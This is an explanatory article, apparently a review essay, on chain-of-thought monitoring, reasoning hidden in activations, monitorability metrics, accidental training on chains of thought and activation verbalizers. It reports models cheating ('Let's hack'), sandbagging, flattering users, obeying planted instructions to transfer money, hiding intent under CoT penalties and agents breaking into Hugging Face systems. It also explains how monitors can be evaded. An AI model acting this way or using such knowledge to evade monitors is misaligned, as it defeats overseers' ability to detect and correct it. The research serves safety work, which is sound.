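# Putting activations into words as a substitute for chain-of-thought monitoring

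## How a language model reasons with and without written steps

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one small piece at a time. Models built for hard problems usually write out steps before they answer, and researchers call these steps the chain of thought. Developers and outside evaluators read them for signs of cheating, deception or sabotage, a practice called chain-of-thought monitoring. Between written words, though, a model does a great deal of arithmetic on long lists of numbers that nobody can read directly. Some researchers now train language models, called activation verbalizers, to translate these numbers into English, and one hope is that overseers could read the translations much as they read the written steps.

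### One forward pass

A model handles text as tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation marks. It looks up a vector for each token (a list of perhaps several thousand numbers) and sends the vectors through a stack of layers, commonly several dozen. It then gives every token in the vocabulary a score for how likely it is to come next. This run, from the text so far to a prediction of the next token, is called a forward pass. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and starts another pass.

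Nearly all current models share an architecture, the transformer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, describe each of its layers as having two parts. Attention moves information from one position in the text to another. A small network, the MLP, then works on each position by itself, and much of a model's recall of facts seems to happen there. Both parts add their results to the vectors already present:

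h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ) stands for the vectors after layer ℓ, and h′(ℓ) for the same vectors after attention has added its output. This running total is called the residual stream, and its vector at one layer and token position is called an activation. Layers pass information to each other through this stream, which is why most tools for reading a model's internals read from it.

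Attention carries information only forward through the text, and each layer can use only what lower layers have computed. Within a forward pass, layer 10 therefore cannot use a result from layer 40, even at a later position in the text.

### Why the number of layers is a limit

Some long calculations need few sequential steps. A thousand numbers can be added in ten rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the resulting sums in pairs, and so on. Other calculations need many, such as squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by some large fixed number, and repeating this a thousand times. Nobody knows a general shortcut for this, and each round needs the result of the one before it. The number of layers in a model limits how many such steps it can do in one forward pass.

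Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this into a measure. They break a network's computation into operations on at most two numbers and count the operations on the longest path from input to output. Operations that run in parallel don't add to the path's length. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest such path that passes through no readable intermediate step. For Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, their upper bounds range from 4,490 for the smallest model they analysed to 11,662 for the largest. Each operation is elementary, such as a single addition, so these figures should not be read as numbers of steps in an argument.

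Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a close variant of the measure and give a rule of thumb for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d the length of the vectors, S the number of tokens in the text, and the brackets round up. For a model with 60 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, the formula gives 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling the length of the vectors adds only 240 to that, while doubling the number of layers adds 4,920. A much bigger model is therefore not much deeper unless it has more layers.

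### What happens when the model writes a step down

A model asked to calculate (7 × 8) − 9 without writing any steps must produce 47 in a single pass, assuming 47 is one token. If it works in order, attention gathers the 7, 8 and 9 at the last position, a middle layer adds a pattern of numbers that represents 56, and later layers subtract 9. The reader sees only 47, because the 56 existed only in the activations. If the model had calculated 54 instead of 56 and answered 45, the text would not show which step went wrong. The model might also have memorised the answer or reached 47 without calculating 56, and the text would be the same.

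A model that can write out its steps can solve 7 × 8 − 9 by writing "7 × 8 = 56" and then "56 − 9 = 47". One forward pass produces the token 56, which the next pass takes as input. The first layer of that pass can therefore use a result that took the whole previous pass to compute. The later pass that produces 47 only has to subtract. A reader can also check the written multiplication.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) examined how DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model, solves small systems of equations. When the model answered at once, the intermediate values appeared at the answer position, with the operands in lower layers and the answer in higher ones. When it wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it.

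A model can do two steps in one pass, so it doesn't need to write down the intermediate 56. Long chains of dependent steps don't fit as easily. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call the written chain a working memory, because it is the only route by which information in a transformer gets from later layers back to earlier ones. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision that answers at once can solve only problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth doesn't grow with the input. With T written steps, it can solve anything that a Boolean circuit with T gates can solve. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) reports that a chain that grows with the logarithm of the input's length adds little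 power, while one that grows in proportion to the input adds substantial power on sequential problems.

Theorems of this sort show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports experiments with small trained transformers on word problems of finite groups, where the input is a list of moves, such as shuffles of a few cards, and the output is their combined effect. Models with a chain of thought were right at every input length, but their accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters erased the chain. Without a chain, accuracy dropped to the level the theory predicts once the input was too long for the model's depth. Older evidence from language models is consistent with these results. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which a model of 6 billion parameters, small by present standards, scored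 20.6% on school mathematics problems with written steps and 5.2% after fine-tuning to answer without them.

None of this guarantees that people can follow the writing, but they usually can because of how models learn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that training a model to predict human text pushes it to use "56" the way people do, since that helps it predict the next word. Activations are under no such pressure, because they only have to be useful to the next layer.

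### Three places where reasoning can hide

The simplest case of reasoning without written steps happens inside one forward pass, as when a model computes an intermediate result such as 56 but never writes it. The number of layers limits how many dependent steps the model can do in sequence, but it can do many computations in parallel within that limit.

Reasoning can also spread over several token positions whose tokens reveal nothing about it. Some models do better when a row of dots separates the question from the answer. With the dots, DeepSeek V3 went from 31% to 61% on systems of equations in tests by Brauer and colleagues. The dots carry no content for a reader, but each one gives the model another column of activations to work in, and the answer position can attend to them. To test whether the model relied on what it stored there, the researchers took pairs of questions that added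 the same number to different facts, such as the age at which Mozart died, and copied the stored contents of the dot positions from one run into the other. The answer to the question they copied from rose from about 96th place in the model's ranking to about 11th, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

Filler tokens such as dots let a model do more computation in parallel but don't add sequential steps, because what the top layers compute at one dot can't feed into the bottom layers at the next. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), an early study of filler tokens, argues that they are therefore unlikely to let a transformer solve problems outside the class that fixed-depth circuits can solve. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that inserting tokens also shifts positions and attention patterns, so extra computation may not be the only reason accuracy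 improves.

Architectures that loop activations remove the cap. A looped transformer sends the vectors through the same layers several times before it writes a token, a technique also known as recurrent depth. OpenAI may have used it in its Astra model, according to an anonymous account relayed by Hashim (2026) in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* Other designs feed the final vector back in as the next input instead of writing a token. Sheffield and colleagues count the hidden depth as that of one pass multiplied by the number of rounds. In the sixty-layer example, a thousand unwritten rounds would give a hidden depth of about 4.9 million, compared with 4,920 for a thousand written tokens. If a model can also save activations to a memory and reuse them in later sessions, Brown-Cohen and colleagues find no bound in terms of the model's size and the length of its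 text.

*Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a taxonomy on the forum LessWrong, uses "neuralese" only for looped reasoning, because people had been using the word for several different things. It also covers encoded reasoning, in which the chain of thought is written out but has a meaning the monitor cannot decode.

### When the written chain is wrong about the answer

A chain of thought can be easy to read and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. For example, a model that found 47 in a leaked answer key could still write out the multiplication, with every line correct. Researchers call a chain faithful to the extent that it reflects the computation that produced the answer, and many chains are not very faithful. Brauer and colleagues summarise the main findings. Turpin and colleagues slipped a bias into the examples in a prompt, and models wrote plausible reasoning that never mentioned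 it. Arcuschin and colleagues found that models also rationalised answers after the fact on ordinary comparison questions with no planted bias. Chen and colleagues planted hints and found that reasoning models often acknowledged using them less than 20% of the time, though the rate was much higher in some settings.

Korbak and colleagues think the chain of thought is worth reading despite these limits, because a safety measure can be useful even if it misses some problems. But they concede that when a task does not require written steps, the reasoning that would reveal misbehavior can stay in the activations while the chain looks harmless. So an overseer has reason to examine the activations even when the model writes at length.

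### What overseers can read now

A monitor is an automated system, often another language model, that requires text as input. It reads a model's chain of thought along with other relevant information and flags anything that looks suspicious. The developer can then block the response, substitute a safer action or have someone review it.

The simplest tool for reading activations is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, and a high total means "yes". Researchers train it on labelled examples, such as activations from deceptive and non-deceptive texts. A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect. A good score shows that the information is present in the activation, but not whether the model uses it.

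The logit lens needs no labels. A model normally turns its vector into scores for tokens only after the last layer, and the lens applies that same final step to a vector from a middle layer. On (7 × 8) − 9, a good result would be "56" ranked near the top in some middle layer. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, used both methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, while it added multi-digit numbers. Early layers held the layout of the sum, middle layers the digit-by-digit totals and the carries, and deeper layers the result, while the last layers prepared the next token for output. Brauer and colleagues ran the lens at every layer and dot position, gave the 50 highest-scoring tokens to a language model to interpret, and recovered the hidden intermediate values 82–94% of the time. Those tasks were about the easiest kind of hidden reasoning to recover, because each had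 only one or two clean intermediate values.

If the lens does give an overseer "56", the written chain would also have shown her that 56 is the product of 7 and 8 and that the next step is to subtract 9. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly argue that any single readable spot in a computation is a snapshot of part of the state, which is far from an explanation of the algorithm. The lack of an explanation matters for each of the jobs that *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, assigns to overseers: auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in operation and investigating incidents afterwards. An investigator in particular often does not know beforehand what she is looking for, so a probe for the right property may not exist.

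To read hidden steps the way people read written ones, an overseer would need a description in words that covers the links between the steps as well as the values, and she would need to get it without guessing the topic first. The description would also have to be true of the activation, since a fluent sentence about a 56 that was never there is worse than no sentence. She would also want some evidence that the model went on to use the 56.

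## The case for keeping reasoning in readable text

Many safety researchers would rather protect the written chain of thought than look for a replacement. In July 2025 about forty of them, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, gave their reasons in a joint paper (Korbak et al.). They think a monitor that reads the chain already catches a good deal of misbehaviour, while tools for reading a model's internals still need research breakthroughs before anyone can rely on them. Their main worry is that developers could lose the readable chain by accident.

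### Why a dangerous plan should show up in the text

The argument for keeping reasoning readable begins with how reasoning models learn. People used to get a chain of thought by asking an ordinary chatbot to think step by step. The chatbot's training had pushed it to make everything it wrote look helpful and harmless, so a clean chain proved little. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring answers. If developers score only the final answer, the chain can contain anything that helps to reach it. The model can then write in its chain that it means to cheat without losing reward, even if it would lose reward for admitting this in its answer.

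Korbak and colleagues give two reasons, necessity and propensity, to expect bad intent to appear in a model's written reasoning. Necessity applies when a plan has too many dependent steps for the limited number of layers in one forward pass, so the model has to write out steps in text that people can usually read. The harms that worry them most, such as a sophisticated cyberattack or a model secretly copying its own weights to an outside computer, would probably take plans of this kind. Propensity is a model's tendency to write down its reasoning even when it doesn't need to. Models that cheated on tasks have written "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage", and one that followed planted instructions wrote "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

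Necessity would make a model write out its reasoning even if it tried to hide its plans. Propensity is a habit, and the model could lose it through more training or because it knows someone is reading. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of monitoring's success so far comes from each. This matters because if models have mostly revealed their plans out of habit, an overseer can learn little from those cases about a model that has a reason to hide them.

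The argument that models need to reason in text on hard tasks also has gaps. Only some of the reasoning has to be in text, so a model could write out the harmless part and keep the incriminating part in its activations. Some harmful acts also need hardly any reasoning. For example, a model with access to a company's accounts could pay the wrong person without a long plan. Korbak and colleagues expect this problem to grow as people trust models with more high-stakes work and as models learn to do more in a single pass.

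Reading chains of thought also helps in less dramatic ways. They can show evaluators that a model had memorised the answers to a test, that a broken tool caused a failure, or that the model knew it was taking a test. The alternatives are often poor. OpenAI pointed out in a 2025 post on cheating in coding tasks that a person cannot realistically review 10,000 lines of complex code written by a more skilled programmer. However, another model can check the chain of thought for a plan to cheat.

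### What monitoring needs from the chain

The obvious objection is that chains of thought are often unfaithful. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, hints swayed models' answers, but the models often did not mention them. *Reasoning for No Reason* notes that the hints swayed the models even though they pointed to wrong answers. If a chain of thought can omit what decided the answer, it may seem a poor place to look for a hidden motive.

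Defenders reply that a monitor doesn't need a complete record. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, give the example of a model that does a long multiplication and uses 2 × 2 = 4 without writing it down. Its chain of thought is not fully faithful, but any monitor that knows 2 × 2 = 4 can follow it. OpenAI, where these researchers work, therefore aims for monitorability, meaning that a monitor can predict some property of the model's behaviour from what it sees. A chain can fall short because the relevant information is missing or because the monitor cannot understand it. The researchers think full faithfulness is more than safety requires and is hard or impossible to measure.

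This covers omissions that a reader can fill in, but not an unmentioned hint, which the rest of the chain may not reveal. Defenders can still argue that models have to write out their reasoning when a task is hard enough. Following a hint on a multiple-choice question takes no written reasoning, so the hint experiments are evidence of what models tend to write down, and provide little evidence about tasks that are too hard to do without writing. The title of a 2025 paper by Emmons and colleagues states the defenders' claim: *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*.

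A more recent paper, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), casts some doubt on that. It introduces a score that requires the chain to be informative only when the model needed it to reach the answer, and reports failures even then. This can happen because a model may need the chain for its calculations and still leave out what led it to favour a certain result. The reply to the objection still holds in a weaker form. Monitoring requires only that serious misbehaviour show up in the chain, and researchers have to test each model to see whether it does.

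### How OpenAI measures monitorability

OpenAI did the largest set of such tests in a paper called *Monitoring Monitorability*. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which summarises the work, describes 13 evaluations in 24 environments. They fall into three kinds:

- Intervention evaluations change one thing in the model's situation, for example by adding a hint to a question. The monitor must find evidence in the chain that the change influenced the answer.
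- Process evaluations use tasks with few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that only certain theorems can solve. Experts list the solutions, and the monitor must tell which steps the model took.
- Outcome-property evaluations use something that researchers can check in the output, such as whether a program cheats its tests. The monitor must predict it from the model's reasoning or actions.

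The main score is g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines as the product of two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. The score is the product of the two, so a monitor that flags 90% of cheating runs and clears 95% of honest ones scores 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. Flagging everything or flagging nothing scores 0, and flagging by coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

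Most of a monitor's alarms can be false even when its score is high. Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 10,000 runs. The monitor above would catch 90 of them, but it would also flag 495 of the 9,900 honest runs, so only about 15% of its alarms would be correct. Whether this is tolerable depends on what happens after an alarm. Korbak and colleagues note that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful if the developer can easily have the model try again.

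In almost every setting that OpenAI studied, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for keeping reasoning in readable text. In tests on OpenAI's o4-mini, the gap also widened when the monitor reasoned for longer. But monitorability was very low on Scruples, which tests whether sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) is visible in the reasoning. Flattery takes no long calculation, so this may be a case where only the model's propensity to write out its reasoning could have helped.

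#### Longer reasoning, more training and bigger models

Models that wrote longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. OpenAI also tracked two of its large reinforcement learning runs, in which monitorability rose in the early steps and then stayed roughly level. The company cautions that these are only two data points and that much larger runs could turn out differently.

One evaluation seemed to show a drop late in a run. It tested for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. Guan and colleagues later traced the drop to a statistical fault. In an intervention evaluation the model answers each question 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without, and the researchers compare how often the behaviour occurs:

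effect = rate with the intervention − rate without it

If a hint raises the rate of an answer from 20% to 80%, the effect is 0.6. Dividing this by 0.8, the rate with the hint, suggests that the hint accounts for about three quarters of those answers, and the metric uses this share. The original method kept every question with an effect above zero. But when an intervention does nothing, about half of all questions will still show a positive effect by chance, and no monitor can detect an influence that doesn't exist. The model had nearly stopped sandbagging, so the score was by then mostly this noise.

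The corrected method uses 60% of the answers to decide whether a question shows a real effect and scores the monitor on the other 40%. From about step 600 of the run, too few questions now pass that test for OpenAI to report a score. This removes the apparent drop, but it also leaves no evidence about how visible sandbagging was later in the run.

A bigger model does more computation for each token it writes, which gives it more room to reason in its activations. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute spanned two orders of magnitude and gave them all reinforcement learning on the same tasks. At equal levels of capability, a small model that reasoned at length was generally easier to monitor than a large one that reasoned briefly. Choosing the small model means using more computation and perhaps giving up a little capability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. OpenAI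 trained each size only once, and the medium model did not fit the trend well, so the magnitude of this tax is uncertain.

In a last experiment, OpenAI asked models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", and this improved monitorability. Reading the new chain of thought helped more than reading the new answer alone. OpenAI interprets this as a sign that its models aren't forthcoming with the user but reveal more in their reasoning. The results are preliminary, but they are consistent with training having constrained the chain of thought less than the answer.

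All these results come from OpenAI, which depends on chain-of-thought monitoring. It helps that OpenAI has released most of the test data and the code for the metric, and that others have begun to use them. For instance, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies the released tests to Beam and to a rival model chosen partly because it exposes its full chain of thought. OpenAI concedes that the tests may be unrealistic and that models may recognise them as tests. The tests also become less informative as models improve, because there is less misbehaviour for the monitor to detect.

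### Can models disguise their reasoning?

To fool a monitor, a model has to write a misleading chain of thought and still solve the task. OpenAI and university researchers tested a simpler ability, which is following instructions about how to write the chain. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, calls this controllability. The researchers created over 13,000 tasks by pairing problems from standard benchmarks with instructions such as writing only in lowercase letters or avoiding certain words.

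The 13 models in the study were bad at controlling their own reasoning. OpenAI reports success rates from 0.1% to 15.4% for current frontier models. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a wider range for the same study, from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, so OpenAI probably no longer counted it as current. Still, its higher rate means that poor control is not a fixed feature of reasoning models.

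The same models followed such instructions in their final answers 37.8% to 69.3% of the time, so they mostly understood what the researchers wanted. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", wrote "Oops I wrote 'XOR' in analysis already" and then used it four more times. For chains of 10,000 characters, The Decoder reports compliance rates of 0.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

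Larger open-weight models had somewhat more control over their chains of thought, while longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced it. In one small model, OLMo-3-7B, control fell by more than a factor of ten during training. Developers keep increasing both model size and reinforcement learning, so it's hard to predict whether future models will have more or less control. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their success rate by up to four percentage points. The researchers did not try fine-tuning models to control their chains of thought, which would be a much harder test.

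OpenAI finds the low scores reassuring, and to some extent they are. A model that can't keep to lowercase would presumably struggle to hide a plot over thousands of words. But hiding a plot may require only one omission, and the tests can't measure how models behave when they have something of their own to hide. Controllability is also only loosely linked to monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared the two across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on which instruction and which monitorability test the researchers used. OpenAI also says that low controllability does not guarantee high monitorability, since training could damage the chain of thought in other ways.

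### How developers could lose the readable chain

Reinforcement learning could make a model's written reasoning drift from ordinary language. When developers reward a model only for correct answers, rather than for predicting human text, a private shorthand might serve it as well as English. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which language models drifted from readable English under this kind of training, but the two OpenAI runs showed no damage to monitorability.

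Developers could also train the chain of thought directly, for example to make it shorter or remove offensive content. They are most tempted to do so when a monitor has just found a model planning to cheat, because penalising the thought seems an easy fix. OpenAI researchers tried this and reported, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *The Most Forbidden Technique*, that it may improve performance in the short run but doesn't eliminate all the misbehaviour and can teach the model to hide its intent. If the model learns to do that, the developer can no longer detect the cheating by reading its chain of thought.

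Training puts some pressure on the chain of thought even when nobody scores it. The same weights produce the chain and the answer, so training a model to give pleasing answers can make its reasoning more pleasing too. Monitoring can also put pressure on the chain over several generations of models. If a developer reads the chains, fixes each training task in which it finds cheating, and trains again, the cheating that remains will tend to be the kind that the chains didn't reveal.

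Finally, a developer could adopt an architecture that doesn't need the text, such as the looped designs that OpenAI may have used in Astra. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk on the joint paper, Korbak calls this probably the most worrying threat. With a looped design, long reasoning might never appear in text, whereas the other pressures make a chain of thought less informative in ways that researchers can hope to measure and reverse.

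### How companies trained on chains by accident

Anthropic and OpenAI have both exposed chains of thought to the reward signal by mistake. Reinforcement learning often uses language models, called graders, to score transcripts. A grader that sees the chain of thought can reward or punish what the model wrote in it, even if nobody intended that.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a 2026 post by the AI safety group Redwood Research, lists the cases at Anthropic. A technical error exposed the chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already affected less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. The Opus 4 case seems to have occurred because the company had not made preventing such training a clear priority.

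Redwood estimates that it should have taken a few person-hours to notice the main error and a couple of person-weeks to build a process to prevent it. One check would be to change only the chain of thought in a sample of transcripts and see whether the reward changes. However, Redwood notes that Anthropic wasn't relying much on chain-of-thought monitoring for its safety claims.

The post praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' chains of thought out of training. In May 2026, OpenAI reported in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that a new automated system had found training runs that had exposed the chain of thought to graders. These included some runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two smaller models. The company found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

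OpenAI had shown a draft to Redwood Research, whose *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the company. Access to the chain of thought made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected training. The reviewer writes that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news had caused him.

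The reviewer is still concerned about rare events. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training transcripts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model mentioned a wish for power in one in a thousand of those, and the grader marked it down each time, that would be only about 15 transcripts in every million. But training runs at this scale are so large that the model might still learn never to mention the wish again. Its monitorability score would not change, because the rest of its reasoning would look the same. The reviewer puts the chance that the training suppressed such signs of bad goals at perhaps 3%. Even then, he thinks the chain of thought would probably still reveal an attempt to do something harmful, but the company would have lost early evidence that the model had bad goals.

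Redwood also doubts that these accidents are the main problem. Developers train new models partly on text from older ones, which can pass on bad habits, and training on answers can also change the chain. In the post on Anthropic, one author guesses that Claude models write out significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, largely because Claude doesn't sharply separate its private reasoning from its output. If so, hiding the chain from graders is sensible but won't be enough to keep it informative.

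### Rules to preserve the chain

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, has endorsed much of this programme. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) asks developers to publish monitorability evaluations, report results where appropriate, and avoid training chains to "look nice". It also asks them to consider monitorability when choosing algorithms, data and architectures, and to prefer architectures that need a written chain for long reasoning. The brief states that other considerations may override these requests. Korbak and colleagues also allow for trade-offs. They suggest that a developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability falls during training, but might also accept a small fall if the model's alignment improves dramatically.

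Neither group asks companies to show their models' chains of thought to the public. Doing so would let outsiders report problems, but companies would soon feel pressure to clean up what their customers read. Training a chain of thought to look presentable is one of the surest ways to make it a less reliable record of the model's reasoning.

OpenAI has acted on part of this. Its policy is to avoid strong training pressure on chains of thought, and it now reports monitorability when it releases a frontier reasoning model and has added results for models back to o3. Outsiders still have to take such reports largely on trust. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would have third parties check them. Companies would disclose the opaque serial depth of all their general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public models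 of six months earlier. These would include internal prototypes, since a company can abandon a design with unreadable reasoning more easily before it has invested much in it. The third party might be able to rely on interviews with staff instead of seeing the architecture, provided that employees could tell it about false statements.

Redwood also proposes tests that go further than asking for lowercase letters. Evaluators would give a model a harmful side task and try to make it avoid detection, first with a simple prompt, then with an optimised one, and finally by fine-tuning it to do the task covertly. If the monitor still caught the model after fine-tuning, that would be good evidence for the necessity argument.

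All of this is voluntary, and some writers want governments or the law involved. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo argue to policymakers that monitoring could become increasingly important for public safety as companies deploy AI where more is at stake. In *Suspicious Minds*, an essay for the legal publication *Lawfare*, Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) argue that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers should not give up accountability for new capabilities. They begin with the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to the AI hosting company Hugging Face and reports of similar incidents at other developers followed. After such an incident, investigators want to know what the agents were trying to do, and without readable reasoning they would have to infer it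 from actions alone.

The Frontier Model Forum asks developers to prefer architectures that need a written chain of thought "until interpretability methods can provide similar levels of insight", which it judges they do not yet do. Its brief gives no test for when they would. OpenAI suggests that its monitorability evaluations could also assess monitors based on a model's internals, which would allow them to be compared with chain-of-thought monitors on the same scale.

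## How activation verbalizers are built and trained

An activation verbalizer takes a vector from inside another model as part of its input and writes sentences about it. By comparison, a linear probe gives an overseer a score, and the logit lens gives her a list of tokens.

Researchers build two kinds of activation verbalizers. An activation oracle answers questions about an activation vector. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, describes the vector without being asked a question. It includes a second model that rebuilds the vector from the description, so researchers can score how much of the vector the description captured.

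### From patched prompts to question answering

The first verbalizers needed no training. SelfIE and Patchscopes, both from 2024, insert an activation into a model's run on an unrelated prompt and let the model put it into words. Barez and colleagues give a Patchscopes prompt that reads "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?". As the model processes this prompt, the user replaces the activation at the question mark with the one she wants to read. The prompt sets up a pattern of repetition, so the model should repeat whatever the inserted activation represents. An activation that held the intermediate result 56 from (7 × 8) − 9 should produce "56".

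Ordinary training never inserts an activation from one text into another, so what a model writes in this situation can be distorted or incomplete. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt therefore trained a model specifically for this task, which they called LatentQA. Each training example consists of an activation, a question and the right answer. Nobody can look up the right answer in an activation, so they planted it. They instructed the target model (the one whose activations they wanted to read) to, for example, evoke "a brief sense of triumphant hubris" in its next reply, and recorded its activations. A matching question was how the assistant crafts its responses, and the answer was that they highlight a sense of self-assured victory. Another language model wrote the instructions, questions and answers.

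A model trained on enough of these examples can answer questions about an activation without seeing the instruction that produced it. Barez and colleagues warn that if the examples are too few or too similar, the model may only memorise superficial links between vectors and answers.

### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, took over the LatentQA method and tested whether more varied training would produce a general-purpose tool. Their oracle starts as a copy of the target model. Its prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations came from, a row of placeholder tokens (one for each activation) and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" While the oracle processes the prompt, the software adds each activation to the oracle's own residual stream at the matching placeholder. It does this at layer 1, near the start of the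 forward pass:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own vector at the placeholder, v is the activation from the target model, h′ is the result, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The formula rescales v to the length of h, keeping its direction, and adds it to h. Activations from different layers can have very different lengths, and v is rescaled so the user doesn't have to adjust for each layer. Pan and colleagues had replaced h instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacement at layer 1, the vectors grew 100,000-fold in length during training.

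The training set has about a million examples of three kinds:

- 64,000 examples come from the LatentQA data. The target model has an instruction to behave in some way, for instance like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about that behaviour.
- 336,000 examples turn seven existing classification datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true or a film review is positive.
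- 600,000 examples ask the oracle to predict the words just before or just after the point where the activation came from.

Context prediction needs no labels because the surrounding text is the answer, so researchers can produce as much of this data as they like from web pages and conversations. The words the oracle must predict never overlap with the words whose activations it receives, so it can't succeed just by recovering the input words from their activations.

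The classification data also carries a risk that the oracle will read back the input. An oracle given the activations of a whole sentence could recover the sentence and then answer the question from the text. Karvonen and colleagues therefore gave it a single activation in two thirds of those examples. They also varied the position of that activation, because an oracle that always saw the same position in training became brittle.

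Training takes little compute by the standards of the field, since it changes only a small set of added weights. It took about 10 hours on one H100 (a graphics processor common in AI work) for an 8-billion-parameter model and about 90 processor-hours for a 70-billion-parameter one. The training data included no activations from models fine-tuned to hide a secret, yet in tests the oracles could sometimes identify such secrets.

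#### What more varied data adds

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether more varied training data helped by training oracles on the LatentQA data alone, then adding classification, then context prediction. Training on all three kinds of data gave the best results in ten of the twelve combinations of model and test they tracked, and results within the margin of error of the best in the other two.

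Adding datasets also adds examples, so the researchers ran a second comparison on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with the number of examples held at 400,000. One oracle trained only on questions with labelled answers, while another used context prediction for 60% of its examples. The second did better on most tests despite training on far fewer labelled questions. An oracle trained on the full million examples did best overall, so both variety and quantity seem to matter.

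Even with these gains, an oracle can be wrong most of the time. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned models on facts about a hundred invented people. They then gave oracles the activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name and asked for that person's favourite food or sport. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with the full training mixture. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but the choice of training data made no clear difference for that model. The researchers did not train the oracles to express uncertainty, and they report that the oracles often answer even when their confidence is low.

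### The round trip in a natural language autoencoder

Researchers train an oracle on answers they already know, but for most activations nobody knows the right description. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead test whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation. Two other researchers had proposed a similar architecture in 2023, and Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related method at about the same time as the Anthropic team.

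An NLA uses three copies of one language model. One copy, the target model, stays fixed and supplies the activations. The activation verbalizer, or AV, turns an activation into text, and the activation reconstructor, or AR, turns the text back into an activation.

The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for four or five snippets of text describing a vector. One token in the prompt is a placeholder, and the software replaces its usual vector with the activation, scaled to a fixed length. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make the activation much longer than a normal token's vector. They suspect this helps it pass through the early layers mostly intact, until it reaches layers that can interpret it. The verbalizer then writes its explanation one token at a time, up to just under 500 tokens.

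The reconstructor is the target model cut off after layer l, where the activation came from. It takes the explanation inside a short fixed prompt and produces a vector at the last token. A learned affine map then multiplies that vector by a matrix and adds a fixed vector to give the reconstruction. The reconstructor is not given the original activation or the text the target model was processing, so it can get information specific to that activation only from the explanation.

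### Scoring the reconstruction

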